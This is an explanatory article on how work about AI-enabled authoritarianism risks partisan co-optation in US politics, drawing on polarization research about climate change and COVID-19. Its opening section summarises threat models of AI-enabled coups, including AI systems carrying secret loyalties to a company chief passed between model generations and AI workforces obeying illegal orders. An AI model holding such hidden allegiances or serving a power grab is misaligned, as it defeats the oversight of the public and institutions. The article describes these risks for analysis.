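# Partisan co-optation of work on AI-enabled authoritarianism

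## What is the worry about partisan co-optation?

Partisan co-optation happens when people take up or dismiss a cause as the property of one political party, whatever its supporters intended. The worry is that this could happen to work on AI-enabled authoritarianism, meaning the use of artificial intelligence to gain, widen or entrench political power that escapes elections, courts and other checks. That work overlaps with AI safety, the research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. The people who do it generally want a hearing from both main parties in the United States. But when they warn that someone might seize power with AI, many listeners will think at once of the sitting president. Those giving the warning may then lose credibility and allies in the president's party, whose votes they need.

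### How AI could help a few people take power

Coups almost never happen in established democracies, partly because they need so many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow the orders, civil servants have to process them and workers have to keep turning up, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and others, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might change once AI outperforms people. With systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, the paper argues, a small group or even one person could seize a state illegitimately without human supporters. It calls this an AI-enabled coup.

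An AI workforce could be loyal only to the leaders of an institution. Forethought imagines a military crisis in which officials hurriedly buy robots to replace soldiers, and the makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality.

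AI could also carry secret loyalties. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a possible scenario to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The chief executive of an AI company tells its systems to build a hidden allegiance to him into the next generation of systems. That generation passes the allegiance on to the one after, and the company eventually sells the resulting systems to the government and the army. Nobody outside the company knows about the allegiance until the chief executive uses it.

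One danger is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or break into military networks. They would not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. They could also use AI without any soldiers, to produce propaganda or search a constitution for legal weak points. That would look less like a coup than like democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the press and other checks on its power.

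Forethought says that all these dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that the two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to have put AI in important positions. It reports that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

Forethought's scenario does not name the president or give a party, and Forethought also counts the heads of AI companies and military officials as likely coup leaders. But it published the scenario in April 2025, three months into Donald Trump's second term, and a reader who admired Trump could easily think the president was meant to be him.

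### Four harms

Officials can dismiss the work as partisan or self-serving without engaging with it. David Sacks, as the White House's AI and crypto czar, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" and accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. (Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain.) Michael Gregory, a philosopher who studies the rule of law, wrote in a June 2026 article on ArcaMax that the administration had argued that AI safety standards "are ideological impositions rather than sound engineering decisions". Gregory is a critic of the administration and thinks it follows an authoritarian playbook, so his summary is not neutral. Both cases concern AI safety in general. Officials would probably treat research on coups the same way,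 since it comes closer to accusing them of something, but this is an inference.

One party can use the cause to attack the other. Democrats, the party out of the White House, have found it useful to attack the AI industry. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quoted Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, as saying "the AI industry controls this White House." Murphy may well believe it, but the harm occurs even if he does. Once a party campaigns on the claim that a few rich people are capturing the state through AI, a researcher who makes a similar claim in a technical report sounds like part of the campaign.

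The other party can then oppose the remedies because of who proposed them. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025), calls this backlash politics, an appetite for undoing whatever one's opponents did, and cites what happened to most of Joe Biden's executive action on AI. Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order on AI in January 2025, as WIRED recounted in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The example is weaker than it looks, because Trump's officials also disliked what the order contained. Trump also kept the AI Safety Institute that Biden's government had set up under the order, which he would not have done if he were reversing Biden's work by blind reflex.

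Leicht expects the same thing to happen in the other direction. After the 2024 election, many AI policy groups began to talk about beating China and securing American supremacy. He thinks they will most likely fail to persuade Republicans and will sound so right-wing that Democrats reject them too. In both directions, much depends on elite cues, which are signals from prominent figures that followers use to learn what people like them think about an issue.

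Researchers may also censor themselves to avoid being dismissed, adopted or opposed in these ways. Much of the AI safety field has roots in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, and people on its online forum have publicly debated whether to speak out on politics. *Politics is an EA blindspot* lists the usual reasons for staying out of open politics: antagonising opponents, losing influence or funding, and polarising the causes the movement cares about most. A commenter under *Is American democracy at risk* argued that taking sides would have made the movement's organisations less effective once Trump had won. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding* was published anonymously, citing a low but real risk of consequences for criticising Trump. It also rejects collective silence, partly because it sees little room for advocacy of any kind without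 democracy.

The same behaviour occurs outside AI. Science's *Trump’s ‘fear factor’* (2025) reported that Rebekah Tromble, a social scientist at George Washington University, quietly announced a new programme to help scientists and journalists facing harassment because she feared it would lose its funding if it drew attention. Times Higher Education's *US scholars self-censoring due to fear of being harassed* (2025) reported on a poll of 760 political scientists, many of whom said they had refrained from certain activities during Trump's second term. These people feared punishment, whereas an AI researcher may leave a president out of a paper to keep access to policymakers, but the silence looks the same to outsiders.

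People in the field disagree about how much they bring partisan co-optation on themselves. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic and attacked it as "woke". Max Winga, in a forum comment, called that reaction "exactly a symptom of experts stepping out of their lane into partisan politics". If he is right, better conduct by experts would solve most of the problem. Others think that parties take sides on issues for their own reasons, such as who their donors are and what their rivals have just said, and that no choice of words by a few researchers would have changed the outcome. Most proposed remedies assume that Winga is at least partly right.

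### Backfire and the choice of words

80,000 Hours gives the most direct advice on avoiding this kind of trouble. Its career guide *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world and calls it "a bit of a minefield". Power concentration here means a small group coming to hold far more unchecked power than everyone else, whether suddenly or gradually. The guide warns that work against it could backfire by galvanising the people who stand to gain from concentrated power, or by giving them ideas, since a detailed account of how a small group might take over could also be used as instructions. It could even start a scramble in which some people try to seize power first because they believe everyone else is trying to. Measures against one would-be ruler can also help another. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company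 to seize power but may make it easier for officials.

This kind of backfire doesn't depend on political parties, so it is broader than partisan co-optation. Both can galvanise opponents, but the opponents differ. Those 80,000 Hours has in mind want the power for themselves, whereas voters or legislators who reject a safeguard because they see it as the other side's idea may have nothing to gain from concentrated power and may even fear it.

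80,000 Hours advises working on things that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits of AI systems. It also suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", a phrase it used in the title of an earlier page, *AI-enabled power grabs*. It thinks that for now most people should keep the risk in mind and leave direct work on it to those well placed to do it.

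Davidson, who helped popularize the word "coups", has come to a similar view. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, he said that being explicit about coups helps people think clearly, but that in many settings the word sounds extreme and seems to accuse individuals. He prefers "system integrity", meaning that an AI system does what its makers claim and that nobody has tampered with it. He would also talk about checks and balances or the rule of law rather than preventing an executive coup.

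Softer words probably do make a warning sound less like a personal accusation, but they may not make it sound less partisan. In the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier describe Democrats as the party that talks of consumer protection and of resisting "a concentration of corporate power". If that description is right, "power concentration" is close to language Democrats already use, perhaps closer than "power grab" is. 80,000 Hours and Davidson base their advice on their sense of how the words sound, and neither reports testing it on Republican or Democratic listeners.

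### Why the remedies need both parties

Two parties dominate national politics in the United States, the Republicans on the right and the Democrats on the left. A bill must pass both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100, and then go to the president, who can sign it or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A minority of senators can also block most bills, because ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. Some budget bills and all appointments are exempt from that requirement, but a law on AI safeguards normally would not be.

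Since early 2010, neither party has held the 60 Senate seats needed to pass an ordinary bill without the other's votes. Republicans held 53 before the elections of 3 November 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). They lost both chambers, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026), published with two races uncalled, gives Democrats at least 54 senators in the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Democrats will therefore need four to six Republican senators to pass an ordinary bill in the Senate. If Trump vetoes it, they will need eleven to thirteen, along with some forty House Republicans.

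A president can act without Congress by issuing executive orders, which are written directions to federal agencies, but the next president can cancel them just as easily. An AI safeguard that exists only as an executive order therefore lasts only as long as presidents support it, and a president who intends to abuse power would especially want to cancel a safeguard against that abuse.

The case for support from both parties is stronger here than for most policies, because these safeguards bind whoever holds office. Forethought's proposals for governments include a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests, a requirement to buy military AI from several suppliers, and a bar on any one person directing enough military AI to stage a coup. The party out of power will usually favor such limits, so the votes that matter are those of the president's own party, and the parties swap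 places every few years. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders would want these limits if they had to choose them behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who would end up in charge. That argument weakens once a safeguard has become a Democratic measure against Trump, because a Republican senator then knows whom it is meant to restrain, and a future Democratic president may see no reason to keep it.

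Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some, such as technically enforced terms of service, can't be removed by any one person, and that others are harder to remove when their supporters have argued for them convincingly. Davidson told AXRP that he wants many parts of society, especially the institutions that act as checks, to agree that nobody should use AI to increase the partisan power of those in office.

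### What would show that the worry is justified

Hostile officials and revoked orders do not prove co-optation, because a government that wants light regulation would reject these proposals whoever made them. Platformer, citing Axios, reports that Trump officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency. The officials seem to have objected to the bills' content, since the legislators belonged to their own party. To find evidence of co-optation, researchers would have to keep the proposal the same and change only the messenger. In an experiment, they could show people one safeguard under a Republican, Democratic or neutral name and compare the support it gets. They could also compare similar state bills with sponsors from different parties.

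If Democratic campaigning is making AI risk a partisan issue, the gap between the parties should widen as the campaigning continues. Penta's *Both parties agree on AI, just not why*, a consultancy's compilation of polls, puts the gap at 12 points on requiring a safety review before companies release new models, which is modest by American standards. Some evidence also suggests agreement across party lines. Semafor noted that all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat in opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, and Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) says local resistance to data centres comes from both progressives and Trump supporters.

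Reflexive opposition would show most clearly after a change of president, if the new administration cancelled safeguards it did not object to in substance and then restored them under another name. Self-censorship is the hardest of the harms to detect, because there is no record of papers that were never written. An anonymous survey could ask researchers on AI and political power what they have left out of their work, and whether they did so from fear or to keep their access. It would also need to establish whether holding back gained them anything, for instance by comparing the meetings, amendments and votes they secured with those of more outspoken colleagues.

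## How does an issue that belonged to no party come to belong to one?

Most people form their view of a new and technical subject by adopting something close to what politicians they trust say about it. These elite cues save effort, but voters may follow them mechanically, with little regard for their accuracy, according to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021). An issue usually becomes associated with a party when the leaders of the two parties start sending different cues about it and enough voters notice. The best-known account of this process is political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992).

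### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller called his account the Receive-Accept-Sample model. A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts or rejects it. When a pollster later asks for an opinion, the person answers from whichever accepted messages come to mind, which is the sampling step. Leaving that step aside, the chance that a message changes someone's opinion is a product:

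chance of opinion change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

People who follow politics closely receive far more messages, but they also reject more of them because, as Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) explain in *The RAS Model*, they are better at telling which ones clash with their own values or party. According to the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist an argument that goes against their leanings only if they know enough to see that it does. A Republican who doesn't know that a proposal came from Democrats, for example, has no partisan reason to reject it.

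As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone proposes a safety rule for AI models, and half the voters in each party favour it at first. Voters who pay little attention to politics have a 10 per cent chance of hearing any given message about the rule, moderately attentive voters 50 per cent, and very attentive voters 90 per cent. Everyone accepts 80 per cent of the messages they hear from their own party's leaders. When voters hear a message that only the other party's leaders back, very attentive voters accept it 20 per cent of the time, moderately attentive voters 40 per cent, and inattentive voters 60 per cent, because they often miss whose message it is. A message can only change the minds of people who disagreed with it.

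If the leaders of both parties endorse the rule, a very attentive opponent has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of switching sides. Of every 100 very attentive voters, 50 began as opponents and 36 of them switch, so support in this group rises from 50 to 86 per cent in both parties.

Now suppose Democratic leaders endorse the rule and Republican leaders attack it. Among very attentive Democrats, the same 36 opponents switch to supporting it. But the Republican attack also reaches the 50 who already favoured the rule, and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of them, or 9, change their minds. Support ends at 50 + 36 − 9 = 77 per cent. Among very attentive Republicans the effects are reversed, and support ends at 23 per cent.

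| Attention to politics (invented numbers) | Support in both parties if leaders agree | Democrats' support if leaders split | Republicans' support if leaders split | Party gap if leaders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 51% | 49% | 2 points |
| Medium | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| High | 86% | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The most attentive voters are closest together when leaders agree and furthest apart when leaders split. Inattentive voters hardly move. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, overall support under the split is 50 per cent in every row, so publicity adds no overall support for the rule, and the rule loses most of its attentive Republican supporters.

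Something close to the first case happened in 1971. President Nixon, a Republican, announced wage and price controls against inflation, a sharp departure from his own policy, and commentators across the political spectrum praised him. Two sets of surveys were under way at the time. In the chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects*, Zaller (1992) reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 per cent almost overnight. Democratic activists mostly favoured controls already and barely moved. The general public became about 10 points more favourable over the following weeks. The largest change was therefore among people who followed politics closely, and it brought the two parties' activists closer to agreement.

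Opinion polls from 2008 provide evidence on the second case. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, examined registered voters' views on eight issues, including government action on global warming, and found that opinions lined up by party most strongly among the best informed. In the best-informed quarter, 89 per cent of those who wanted to stay in Iraq opposed government action on warming, against 37 per cent of those who wanted to pull out. It's hard to see what the war has to do with the climate, except that the same politicians took sides on both. Zaller accepted that this is only an impression, since well-informed people might have reached these positions by reasoning from their own values.

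### Where the model falls short

Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model on Canada's 1988 election, in which the Conservatives campaigned for a free trade agreement with the United States and the Liberals and New Democrats campaigned against it. They used a survey of 3,609 voters over 47 days of campaigning. The results supported the receiving half of the model. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65 per cent knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States, compared with 30 per cent of the least aware third.

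The accepting half of the model did not hold up, because highly aware voters were no more likely than others to form an opinion that matched their leanings. Among people who leaned against the agreement, the estimated chance of supporting it fell over the campaign by 66 points for the least aware and 55 points for the most aware. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when parties debate an issue intensely enough, everyone who hears their messages can connect them to their own values. They also argue that the model is hard to refute because its predictions depend on a message's intensity and familiarity, which nobody has defined precisely. One election can't settle the matter, but this one suggests that an intense campaign can divide inattentive voters too.

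Zaller has changed his mind about where partisan positions come from. His book included a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where science-minded experts of different political leanings work out good policies and the public learns about them from trusted leaders. He now thinks that interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians do more to start new partisan policies, and that parties are largely coalitions of such groups, each wanting office-holders committed to its own cause. If he is right, organised groups inside the parties will have more say than researchers over whether a safeguard becomes a Democratic or a Republican cause. That would weaken the argument of people such as Winga, who blame experts for going beyond their expertise.

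He also doubts that voters hold the resulting opinions strongly. He cites work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters readily adopt the positions of their party's president or candidate but give those positions little weight when they vote. Many of a party's supporters may therefore repeat its line on AI without caring about it. Their representatives could still feel bound by it, because the activists and interest groups who help choose candidates do care.

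The formula also multiplies two probabilities, so its result can't fall below zero, and a message from the other side can at worst have no effect. If that were right, a Republican who heard a Democrat warn about a danger might ignore the warning but wouldn't become less worried because of it. Research on climate change suggests that people do sometimes become less worried in this situation.

### Climate change

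Before the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, Republicans and Democrats held similar beliefs about climate change. By 2000 Gallup found a 14-point gap between the parties in the share who worried about it a great deal, and by 2017 the gap was 49 points. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula cite these figures in *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre. They argue that most people have misunderstood the cause of this divide.

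Merkley and Stecula studied news coverage of climate change from 1984 to 2014 and found that politicians appeared in about a quarter of it around the time of the Kyoto Protocol and in more than half by 2014. People or organisations that denied climate change appeared in no more than a quarter of articles, and stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45 per cent of coverage in 1997 to around 10 per cent in 2014. The usual explanation for why the issue became partisan is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks misled the public, helped by journalists who gave both sides equal space, but these findings seem to give it only limited support.

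Most of these politicians were Democrats. At various points Democratic leaders appeared in more than half of all news stories on climate change, while the Republican share fell after 2001 to less than 10 per cent. Between 90 and 100 per cent of the Democrats' messages supported climate science or action on emissions. Republican messages were mixed. Under 20 per cent of them cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency, and more than 40 per cent opposed either the science or action on emissions during Barack Obama's second term. A Republican following the news would have heard many clear warnings from Democrats and little from Republicans, whether for or against.

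*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. The researchers used software to count party cues and other possible influences in the news over the same period. Scepticism among Republicans changed along with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, and the Democratic cues tended to come before the changes in scepticism. The researchers then ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more sceptical views.

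Merkley and Stecula think Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president and presidential candidate, is the clearest example. After his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, climate change dominated the news. In 2007 Gore featured in nearly a quarter of the main television networks' climate stories and in more than half of those on Fox News, the channel most popular with conservatives. Three-quarters of Republicans disliked him. He probably did more than anyone to make Americans aware of climate change, but Merkley and Stecula think he also did a lot to divide them over it. They describe a trade-off in which the more attention an issue gets, the more likely the parties are to fight over it.

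Other researchers give Republican politicians more of the blame. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins studied American opinion on climate change from 2002 to 2010, taking account of the weather, the economy and media coverage. As quoted by The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, they concluded that the two strongest influences were Democratic statements in Congress, which raised public concern, and Republican votes there, which lowered it. This seems to conflict with the idea that Democratic messages backfired. Part of the difference may be that they measured concern across the whole public, which can rise even as concern among Republicans falls. Their result also shows a weakness in counting only what politicians say in the news, because a party that says little about climate change still sends a cue if it votes against every bill.

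Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution, another subject on which many conservatives disagree with the scientific consensus. How much news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. The United States was also the only country he studied where greater political interest went with more scepticism about climate change among conservatives and more belief in it among liberals. In a survey experiment, Tesler found that Americans would probably doubt man-made warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. A similar shift in Congress on evolution would not affect Americans' views on that subject, presumably because people form them early in life and for religious reasons.

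Tesler agrees with Merkley and Stecula that politicians drove the division over climate change, and they disagree mainly about which ones. Tesler's experiment suggests that Republican leaders could have prevented much of it, and Merkley and Stecula accept that Republicans bear responsibility for failing to speak up. Neither account gives much support to the view that voters simply lacked facts. Merkley found the view of expert bodies in almost 60 per cent of relevant news stories on climate change, about 30 per cent on genetically modified food and under 10 per cent on nuclear power. Climate change still became one of the most partisan subjects in the country.

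A rival explanation puts less weight on politicians and the press. Magnus, an econometrician in Amsterdam, models climate opinion in American counties and finds that social pressure matters far more than media. In his model, even if Republicans controlled all the media and only right-wing news were available, concern about climate change in Democratic counties would rise slightly. Neighbours and friends may matter more than the news once a community has taken a side. The model doesn't explain how the community came to take that side, which the work on cues tries to do.

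### COVID-19

With COVID-19 the same thing happened in months instead of decades. Many Republican leaders first dismissed the virus as a hoax or as no worse than flu. They changed their minds as the situation worsened, and Merkley and Stecula report that Republican voters changed with them. For a short time the leaders of both parties sent similar cues, but then they diverged again, and so did the public.

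Jon Green and colleagues measured how the parties diverged on the pandemic in a 2020 paper on the tweets of members of Congress. Democrats wrote about the pandemic more often and emphasized the danger to public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China and businesses. Voters who followed only one party's members would have come away with a different idea of the problem from voters who followed only the other's, even where the parties did not contradict each other.

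Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky looked at voters instead, surveying Americans in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 outbreak. They found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report taking the precautions that health officials recommended. Party divided respondents more consistently than the other traits they examined. This goes further than the climate polls, which mostly record what people say they believe, because these respondents were reporting how they behaved during an epidemic that could kill them.

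Their survey can't show that politicians caused the difference. Republicans were also more likely to live in rural places that the virus reached later, and statistical controls can account for such things but never remove every doubt. To address this problem, Alexandra Flores and colleagues ran an experiment in several countries, including the United States, and reported the results in 2022. They showed people plans for managing the pandemic and varied who was proposing them. People supported a plan less if it came from the other party's politicians than from their own. Plans from nonpartisan experts, or from politicians of both parties together, had the broadest support.

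Canada's response to COVID-19 offers a comparison outside the laboratory. Merkley and several colleagues examined federal MPs' social media posts from the spring of 2020 and found nobody in any party playing down the threat. They also surveyed the public and found that party made little difference to whether Canadians kept their distance from one another. The leaders agreed and voters of all parties responded in much the same way, as Zaller's model implies. Canadians can also divide along party lines, as they did sharply over free trade in 1988 when their leaders disagreed.

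But Canada differs from the United States in many other ways, including its health system and its press, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the calm was due to the politicians. It also covers only the early months, when people everywhere were frightened and governments had not yet asked them to live with restrictions for long.

### Arguments still persuade people

Experiments suggest that people respond to more than party cues, so it can still be worth making a good case to those whose party leader has rejected it. In 2011 the political scientist John Bullock described policy proposals to people in some detail and told them which party's legislators were in favour. The party positions influenced people, but the content of the policy influenced them at least as much and sometimes much more. Earlier experiments had often given people so little information about the policy that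 they had almost nothing except the party's position to go on.

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this more directly in 2023. They showed supporters of Donald Trump and Joe Biden arguments and evidence on a wide range of policy issues, sometimes also telling them that their own leader took the opposite view. Learning the leader's view changed people's opinions, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments had about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. In an invented example, if a leader's opposition cuts support for a rule by 10 points and a good argument raises it by 4, support among people who encounter both falls by about 6 points.

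This is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans stop listening once their leader has spoken, and it gives some encouragement to people who want to make the case for AI safeguards to both parties. It doesn't contradict the climate research, because Tappin and colleagues tested whether people are open to a good argument that their own leader rejects, while Merkley and Stecula tested what happens when the other party's leaders endorse a position. A Republican might well be open to an argument against Trump's position and still react against it when a prominent Democrat makes it.

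These experiments are also a limited guide to a technical subject, because the researchers put the arguments in front of the participants. Outside an experiment, most voters will hear that a politician supports or opposes an AI bill and never read a paragraph about what is in it. In terms of Zaller's formula, the experiments by Bullock and by Tappin and colleagues show that the chance of accepting an argument stays well above zero, but they set the chance of receiving it close to one, which no advocate can do.

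### What polls and experiments can each establish

Studies of polls and news coverage track changes over years among people who chose their own news and heard many messages at once. They can show whether politicians' statements or the change in opinion came first, and how large the change became, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused it. The quarterly data Merkley and Stecula used cover 14 years, or at most 56 points in time, and those years also included a severe recession, a new president and the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. Any of these could have made Republicans more sceptical of climate change just when Democrats were talking about it most.

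The cues also depend partly on public opinion because, as Zaller points out, politicians often say what they expect voters to want. If Republican politicians turned against climate policy because they sensed that their voters already disliked it, researchers studying news coverage could easily conclude that the politicians had changed their voters' minds.

Experiments deal with both problems, because the researcher decides at random who sees which message. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) call them an ideal method for studying leaders' influence, since the researcher knows what each person has seen and nobody can choose only the messages they like. But experiments are less realistic. Participants usually see one message once and answer questions straight away, so a typical experiment can't measure whether the effect lasts for a week or grows with repetition. Participants recruited on Mechanical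 Turk are also not a random sample of Americans.

An experiment also measures only how people react to a partisan message now, so it can't show how the issue became partisan. Republicans who turned more sceptical when they saw Democrats endorse climate science had already heard for decades that Democrats cared about the climate. The same experiment on a subject that neither party had claimed might have found a smaller effect. Tesler's comparison of climate change with evolution shows that reactions also vary by subject. AI and political power is a new and complicated issue, the kind on which Merkley and Stecula expect the strongest effects.

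The evidence that cues divide voters is convincing mainly because the two kinds of study agree. There is less evidence of backlash against the other party's messengers. It comes from one detailed study of the news, one experiment by the same two researchers, and, less directly, the pandemic experiments. Those experiments show that people like a plan less when opponents propose it than when their own side does, but backlash would mean liking it less than if nobody had spoken at all.

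### Early signs

Several things happened early in both the climate and the COVID-19 cases:

- The remedy needed a large act of government, so politicians had to talk about it and scientists no longer did most of the explaining. Merkley and Stecula contrast this with genetically modified food, which Americans were already eating without Congress having to decide anything.
- One party's politicians talked about the subject far more than the other's. Democrats did so on the climate for years and in the first tweets about the pandemic.
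- The parties stressed different parts of the problem before they openly contradicted each other. Republicans wrote about China and businesses when Democrats were writing about public health, and for years Republican messages on climate change were more often vague than hostile.
- A politician whom the other side already disliked became the face of the subject. For climate change it was Gore, and for the pandemic it was Trump, who gave televised briefings on it in the spring of 2020.
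- A gap between the parties opened in the polls while it was still modest enough to overlook.

None of these signs proves that an issue will split. Researchers noticed them by looking back at two issues that did, and nobody has counted how many issues showed the same signs and did not split. The last sign is also the hardest to interpret at the time. The climate gap was 14 points in 2000, only slightly wider than the 12-point gap that Penta reported on safety reviews for AI models. The questions are different, so the comparison is rough, but an issue with a gap of that size may or may not go on to split.

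## How did AI safety become a partisan label in Washington?

In 2023 neither party was identified with AI safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a congressional hearing that regulation was "essential". Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, relied on one Democrat and two Republicans to prepare AI legislation. By the end of 2025 the president's chief adviser on AI was calling Anthropic, the company most vocal about safety, "left-wing", and the administration had removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute. Documents and speeches show when most of the steps in between happened, but the causes are still open to argument.

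### Biden's order and civil rights

President Biden opened *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), signed on 30 October 2023, by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, weaken competition and create risks to national security. His instructions to agencies were just as broad. Companies building "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could also do serious harm, had to give the government the results of their safety tests. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 officials had also produced guidance on AI in sensitive government work such as benefits, and a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI.

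Only the sharing of test results is AI safety in the strict sense, but Biden put all of these measures under a title that began with the word "safe". Two days later, Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke in London during a British summit on extreme risks. She called those risks profound but said that harms already happening "also feel existential" to many people, and then talked about faulty and discriminatory systems. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reads the speech as an implicit response to the summit's agenda.

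So Republicans had some basis for their later complaint that the order carried a social agenda. But the health rule extended nondiscrimination requirements to a new tool, which is different from the diversity programmes Republicans were attacking, and companies would have had to hand over their test results even without the rule. Combining safety with civil rights was also not left-wing in itself. Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government* summarises an order from Trump's first term that told agencies to protect privacy, civil rights and American values when they used AI, and listed safety among its principles.

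### The story about the funders

On 13 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his executive order on AI, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, funded the network. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the foundation's money. Through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It had also given over $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank that Washington relies on for technical advice. Bordelon described the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and quoted critics who feared that AI licensing would protect both companies from competitors. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that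 such rules would fall hardest on companies with vast resources, and Horizon's director said the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals.

The article gives little evidence that the network was partisan. Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the two Republicans working with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow, though Young's worked mainly on biosecurity. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Several of the critics Bordelon quoted were on Biden's side of politics, if they were on either. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dismissed talk of catastrophe as "speculative science fiction" and worried that it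 would distract Congress from the harms of systems already in use.

The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, added the party label when it summarised the article, calling Open Philanthropy a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. The label had some basis, since Moskovitz has given heavily to Democratic campaigns, but it is a poor guide to what the fellows did in Republican offices. Critics on the left disliked the same people for other reasons. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused them of using their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish policy on China.

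The executive order did far more to tie the network to one party. In December, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) repeated Bordelon's finding that RAND had helped shape the order. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had both worked in Biden's White House. From then on, critics of the order could describe it as the work of one donor's friends inside one administration. RAND maintained that its funders did not influence its conclusions.

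### Safety as censorship

Investors were linking AI safety to censorship before there was an executive order on AI to attack. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay against what he called doomers. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, reported that Andreessen compared AI guardrails to social media moderation and accused "partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their views on AI. Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far. Companies had voluntarily adopted the guardrails people complained about at the time, such as ChatGPT's refusal to answer hateful or violent requests.

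The June essay also accused the heads of AI companies of wanting rules to protect them from competition. A month later, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", with rules that only firms with "fleets of lawyers" could satisfy. He compared the situation to Prohibition, distinguishing earnest reformers from businesses that use a reform to shut out rivals. Four months after the essay, Politico wrote about Open Philanthropy, whose ties to OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to show who was seeking such rules and who was funding the effort.

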